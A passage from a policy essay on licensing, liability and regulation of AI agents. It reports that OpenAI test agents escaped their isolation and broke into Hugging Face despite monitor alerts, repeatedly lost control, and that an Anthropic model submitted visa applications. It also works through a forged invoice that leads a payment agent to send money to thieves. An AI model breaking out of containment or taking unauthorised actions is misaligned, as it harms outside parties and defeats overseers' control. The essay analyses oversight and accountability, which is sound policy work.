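| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI did not know |
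| 19 July | A third alert, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI stopped the tests, and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company handled its alerts, so this part of the history comes from OpenAI's own account.

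The monitoring tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, but nobody stopped the test in response. In a dynamic safety case, the alert would have counted against the claim that the agents were isolated, and the case for continuing would have been unsupported until someone showed that the isolation still held. OpenAI has since adopted a rule with a similar effect. Staff are expected to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

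OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running on these tests, and the company made this estimate after studying the incident. A kind of misbehaviour it had never seen would be a harder test of the monitor.

In later experiments, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and scaffolding from one of its commercial products, and their tendency to break into outside systems during this test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. That is reassuring about the product, but a customer who replaced the scaffolding might lose most of the protection. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so a larger computing budget can make an agent more capable but also worse behaved.

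*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. A regulator with the power to suspend would have needed this information in June.

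## Who would hold the licence for an AI agent, and who would answer for harm?

A British nuclear site has one operator, so the regulator knows whom to license. Several organisations can be involved in an AI agent. One trains the model, another adds the scaffolding and tools and sells the agent, and a third deploys it in its business, where an employee gives it work. OpenAI and Anthropic both train the model and build the agent for some products, but other agents come from smaller companies that pay to use another company's model.

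The model developer, the agent's builder, the deployer or the user could hold the licence. The model developer can correct a fault in every product that uses its model, but may not know what those products do. The builder chooses the agent's tools and can test them with the model. The deployer knows its suppliers or patients and decides how much the agent may do unsupervised. The user usually has the least information and the least money. Under British law, an authorised company will be responsible for how a car drives itself, and the person in the driving seat will largely be exempt from liability.

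### One harmful payment

Suppose the agent that pays small businesses' invoices comes from a start-up, which rents its model from a large developer. One of the start-up's customers is a shop that imports tiles. The shop's bookkeeper set the agent up and reads its daily summary.

The agent's original payment tool rejects any account not on the shop's list of suppliers. The start-up then adds a foreign payments tool that takes the account number from the invoice. Thieves email a forged invoice in the name of the shop's Portuguese supplier, the agent sends them £48,000, and the bank can't recover it.

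| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Could it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The model sometimes trusts forged documents | Train the model to be more suspicious, and warn builders | Easily |
| Start-up that built the agent | The new tool skipped the supplier check, and its tests used only genuine invoices | Keep the check, or test with forgeries | Once, but not for hundreds of customers |
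| Tile shop | A release note had announced foreign payments | Require approval above £5,000 | It has already lost the money |
| Bookkeeper | Nothing until the daily summary arrived | Very little | No |

The start-up could have prevented the loss most cheaply, because an engineer might restore the supplier check in a day. If the agent makes a million payments a day and 1% go abroad, customers would spend 833 hours a day checking the foreign payments by hand, at five minutes each. Retraining the model would cost far more than a day of an engineer's time and might not work.

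That makes the start-up the natural licence holder for this agent. But if the thieves fool the agent at 300 businesses, the losses would come to £14.4 million, which could bankrupt the start-up. The licence would have to require insurance or some other source of money to cover such losses.

Slightly different facts would change who was at fault. The model developer might have replaced the model under the same name without telling the start-up that the new version was easier to fool. Or the shop might have had an approval limit and turned it off because the requests were annoying. A licence can't settle who is at fault in advance, but the law can specify whom the victim claims from first. British nuclear law makes the site operator strictly liable. A similar rule here would let the shop claim from the start-up, which could then try to recover the money from the model developer, though the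 developer's standard contract would probably make that difficult.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators also answer for harm done by outsiders if their security was inadequate. It argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when other people misuse their systems. This is persuasive for the start-up, which removed the check that would have stopped the thieves, but less so for a model developer that had no way of seeing the tool.

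Ordinary law gives the shop only partial protection. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including defects that their updates introduce. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company that has lost money would have to rely on its contract or prove negligence. The EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

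### Records, insurance and the power to stop

Nobody could fill in the table above without good records. The bank needs to know that an agent made the payment, which version made it and whose agent it was. An agent identifier can supply this information. The start-up registers the agent, and each payment request carries a cryptographically signed code that identifies the builder, the customer and the current version of the model and tools. The bank checks the signature before it acts on the request. If the identifier names only the product, investigators can't tell whether the payment came before or after the update.

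The shop also needs a record of the agent's delegated authority, because an identifier doesn't establish what the agent had permission to do. The record could be a signed statement that this agent may pay listed suppliers up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day until the end of March. With those limits in place, the bank would have refused the £48,000 payment however the agent had assessed the invoice. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second should receive no more authority than the first had. Otherwise, an agent with a £5,000 limit could pass a larger payment to a less restricted agent.

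A useful log would record the forged email, the agent's call to the payment tool, any approval, and the version of each component. The start-up has a motive to delete an embarrassing log, so a copy should be stored where the start-up cannot edit or delete it. These logs also contain customers' private correspondence, so a regulator would have to limit who can read them and for how long.

These records help only if someone reports the incident. A single shop might blame its own bookkeeper, but a regulator that received 20 similar reports in a morning could trace them to the same update. Reports of near misses, such as a forged invoice that the bank caught, would give an earlier warning.

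Insurance is straightforward when errors are independent. Suppose one payment in a million goes to the wrong person, at an average cost of £5,000. With a million payments a day, losses are about £1.8 million a year, or £37 for each of 50,000 customers. But one faulty update could cost 500 customers £48,000 each on the same day, a total of £24 million, or about 13 years of ordinary losses. An insurer would therefore probably limit its cover or insist that updates go to a few customers first.

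The United States faced an extreme version of this problem with nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap makes quick compensation possible, but it doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do, and someone outside the industry has to bear the losses above it.

Several parties can stop an agent, some faster or with less disruption than others. The shop can cancel its agent's authority, and the start-up can turn off the foreign-payments tool for everyone. The model developer can cut off the start-up's access, but this would also halt thousands of harmless payments. A licence should specify who must act first and how quickly. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at the first alert before the Hugging Face break-in, but did not.

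### Duties to report are not licences

The main AI laws now in force require a company to publish a safety document, and the company can release its model as soon as it has done so. If it needed a licence, it would have to wait for approval, which might be refused.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophe, so it would not cover the tile shop's £48,000, and it is unclear whether it would cover the break-in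 at Hugging Face, which physically hurt nobody.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

The EU AI Act goes further. According to Kierans and colleagues, it presumes that a general-purpose model has the most powerful kind of abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must assess and reduce such a model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, though the European Commission can later require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

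For "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, the Act will also divide duties along the supply chain. The provider must build in logging, and the deployer must keep the logs for at least six months and appoint competent people to oversee the system. A company that puts its own name on a system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. This is a sensible way to treat the start-up, but an invoice agent probably isn't high-risk.

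| Scheme | Who has duties | Must a regulator approve first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | No, but the Commission can step in later |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Providers and deployers | Usually not, because most providers in the listed uses assess their own systems |
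| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | No |

### The White House accord

The American federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

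In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were considering whether to make the commitments binding.

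The administration's AI task force has since pressed companies to report incidents. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

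On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates to carry out the accord. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

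Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors AI labs hire have no deadline for finishing their audits. The labs also choose and pay the auditors, so an auditor who is too critical may lose a customer. A licensing authority could reduce that pressure by appointing the auditor itself and charging the lab.

The accord may still have some legal effect. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can already matter in American negligence cases, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio, although most tugs had none. If a developer adopts minimum standards and then ignores them, an injured person's lawyer will have strong evidence, but the court will see it only after the harm has occurred.

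### Proposals for a real licence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to favour transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Under his proposal, frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release that threatened public safety.

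The November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the general pace of development. The plan would also let the government block risky training, including tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

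The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. The difference is understandable, because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. It also suggests that voluntary commitments can achieve little when keeping them would put a company at a serious disadvantage.

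The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme, but not to pass it, before deploying an advanced system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nobody could hold a licence for the systems it outlaws.

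Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The White House's proposed legislative framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies (summarised in AGORA, 2026, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*).

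Governments could instead license agents by task or sector. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, observes that many risks depend more on what a system does in a particular setting than on the underlying model's abilities. Britain already has regulators for medicines, aviation, finance and nuclear power. A financial regulator understands fraud and already deals with banks, so it could license the invoice agent.

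Sector licensing would work well for the invoice agent but badly for a general assistant. An agent that pays bills, books flights and answers medical questions might need three licences, and each regulator would see only part of its behaviour. A sector licence would also miss dangers that arise before anyone deploys the model. Kierans and colleagues note that a general-purpose model may become dangerous during training, as it develops abilities that could help it deceive people or get round safety measures. Regulators would therefore need to oversee the model's developer separately, even if the builder is licensed for a task.

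### Arguments over licensing

Supporters of licensing want somebody to examine the evidence before the public bears the risk. That matters most for harm that compensation can't repair, such as an epidemic. They also want one company to be answerable from the start, so that four companies don't spend years blaming each other. In the invoice case, a licensing authority could have asked the start-up whether its tests included forged invoices, a simple question that nobody else had a duty to ask.

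Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He was accusing a leading company of seeking rules that would serve its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf instead objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

Anthropic's interest is a good reason to examine the details of its plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. A wait that applies only to much stronger models would mainly restrain the leading companies, including Anthropic. Compulsory testing is more likely to protect them. If a review costs $5 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

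Exempting small companies, as SB 53 does, avoids this problem for models. It wouldn't work for agents, because the start-up was the company most responsible for the bad payment. A lighter licence for limited tasks would be better than an exemption. An agent that can pay only listed suppliers, up to £5,000, could qualify by passing standard tests, while one with unlimited access to a bank account would need a full safety case.

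Critics also worry that slow review could leave customers with a faulty version while its replacement waits for approval. A regulator could let the company make urgent repairs immediately and review them afterwards, provided the company didn't add new abilities at the same time.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate. Their developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them, so suspending a licence would have little effect after release. Foreign developers may ignore a national licence. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on AI chips. A government can also regulate the businesses within its reach. If banks accept payment requests only from registered agents, the tile shop can't use an unregistered one, whoever trained the model. This wouldn't stop a criminal from running a downloaded model to attack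 other people's computers.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) puts more weight on society's ability to withstand harm, which it calls the most neglected defence against AI risks. For the tile shop, this could mean that banks hold large payments to new accounts for a day and telephone the customer. Such a rule would stop payments on forged invoices whether a licensed agent, an unlicensed one or a bookkeeper had accepted them. For ordinary fraud, it is probably better value than licensing. This kind of defence offers less protection from a new biological weapon, because even a well-prepared country could suffer many deaths before its defences worked.

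### Could a regulator do the work?

Amodei acknowledges an old objection to regulation, that officials often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated technology. Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, released the 12 models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested from a single year. If ten people needed three months to review each safety case, the work would take

12 models × 10 people × 3 months = 360 months of work

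or 30 people working full time. That is feasible. The institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 employees, though they cover much more than frontier models.

Licensing AI agents would take many more people. If 2,000 companies applied and two people spent two weeks on each application, the regulator would need about 174 reviewers working 46 weeks a year, not counting the work of reviewing updates. It would have to reserve full reviews for agents that can do serious harm.

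The evidence for a safety case can take longer to review than the argument. When Anthropic searched its records for security incidents, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 767,000 hours. A regulator reviewing that much evidence would also have to use AI, preferably from a different company, because another model from the same developer might miss the same things.

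A regulator also needs staff who understand how developers train models, and the companies it regulates will pay such people more. One solution is to use outside evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require arrangements like Anthropic's with METR. Such evaluators can find things that officials wouldn't know to request. But if Anthropic can end the arrangement at will, METR is less independent than an inspector with a legal right of entry.

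### California's case against OpenAI

California has no licensing law for AI agents, so it has tried to hold OpenAI to account in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, about four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By contrast, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the collision in San Francisco.

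California alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The claims rely on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the state must persuade a judge that those laws cover a failed experiment, but it doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke the terms of a licence.

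OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation it had commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. These are reasonable points about its conduct since July, but they don't answer the allegation that it ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

Access to evidence is already in dispute. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says its subpoenas produced "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted messages. A licence could have required OpenAI to provide full incident records in order to continue testing, whereas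 the attorney general now has to seek them through litigation.

California is seeking civil penalties from OpenAI of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion. Florida's separate lawsuit over ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), it also claims strict liability, so a court may have to decide whether an AI company can owe damages without being at fault.

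The changes California wants may matter more than the penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta has asked the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could impose conditions much like a licence's, but it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to write it without a regulator's technical staff.
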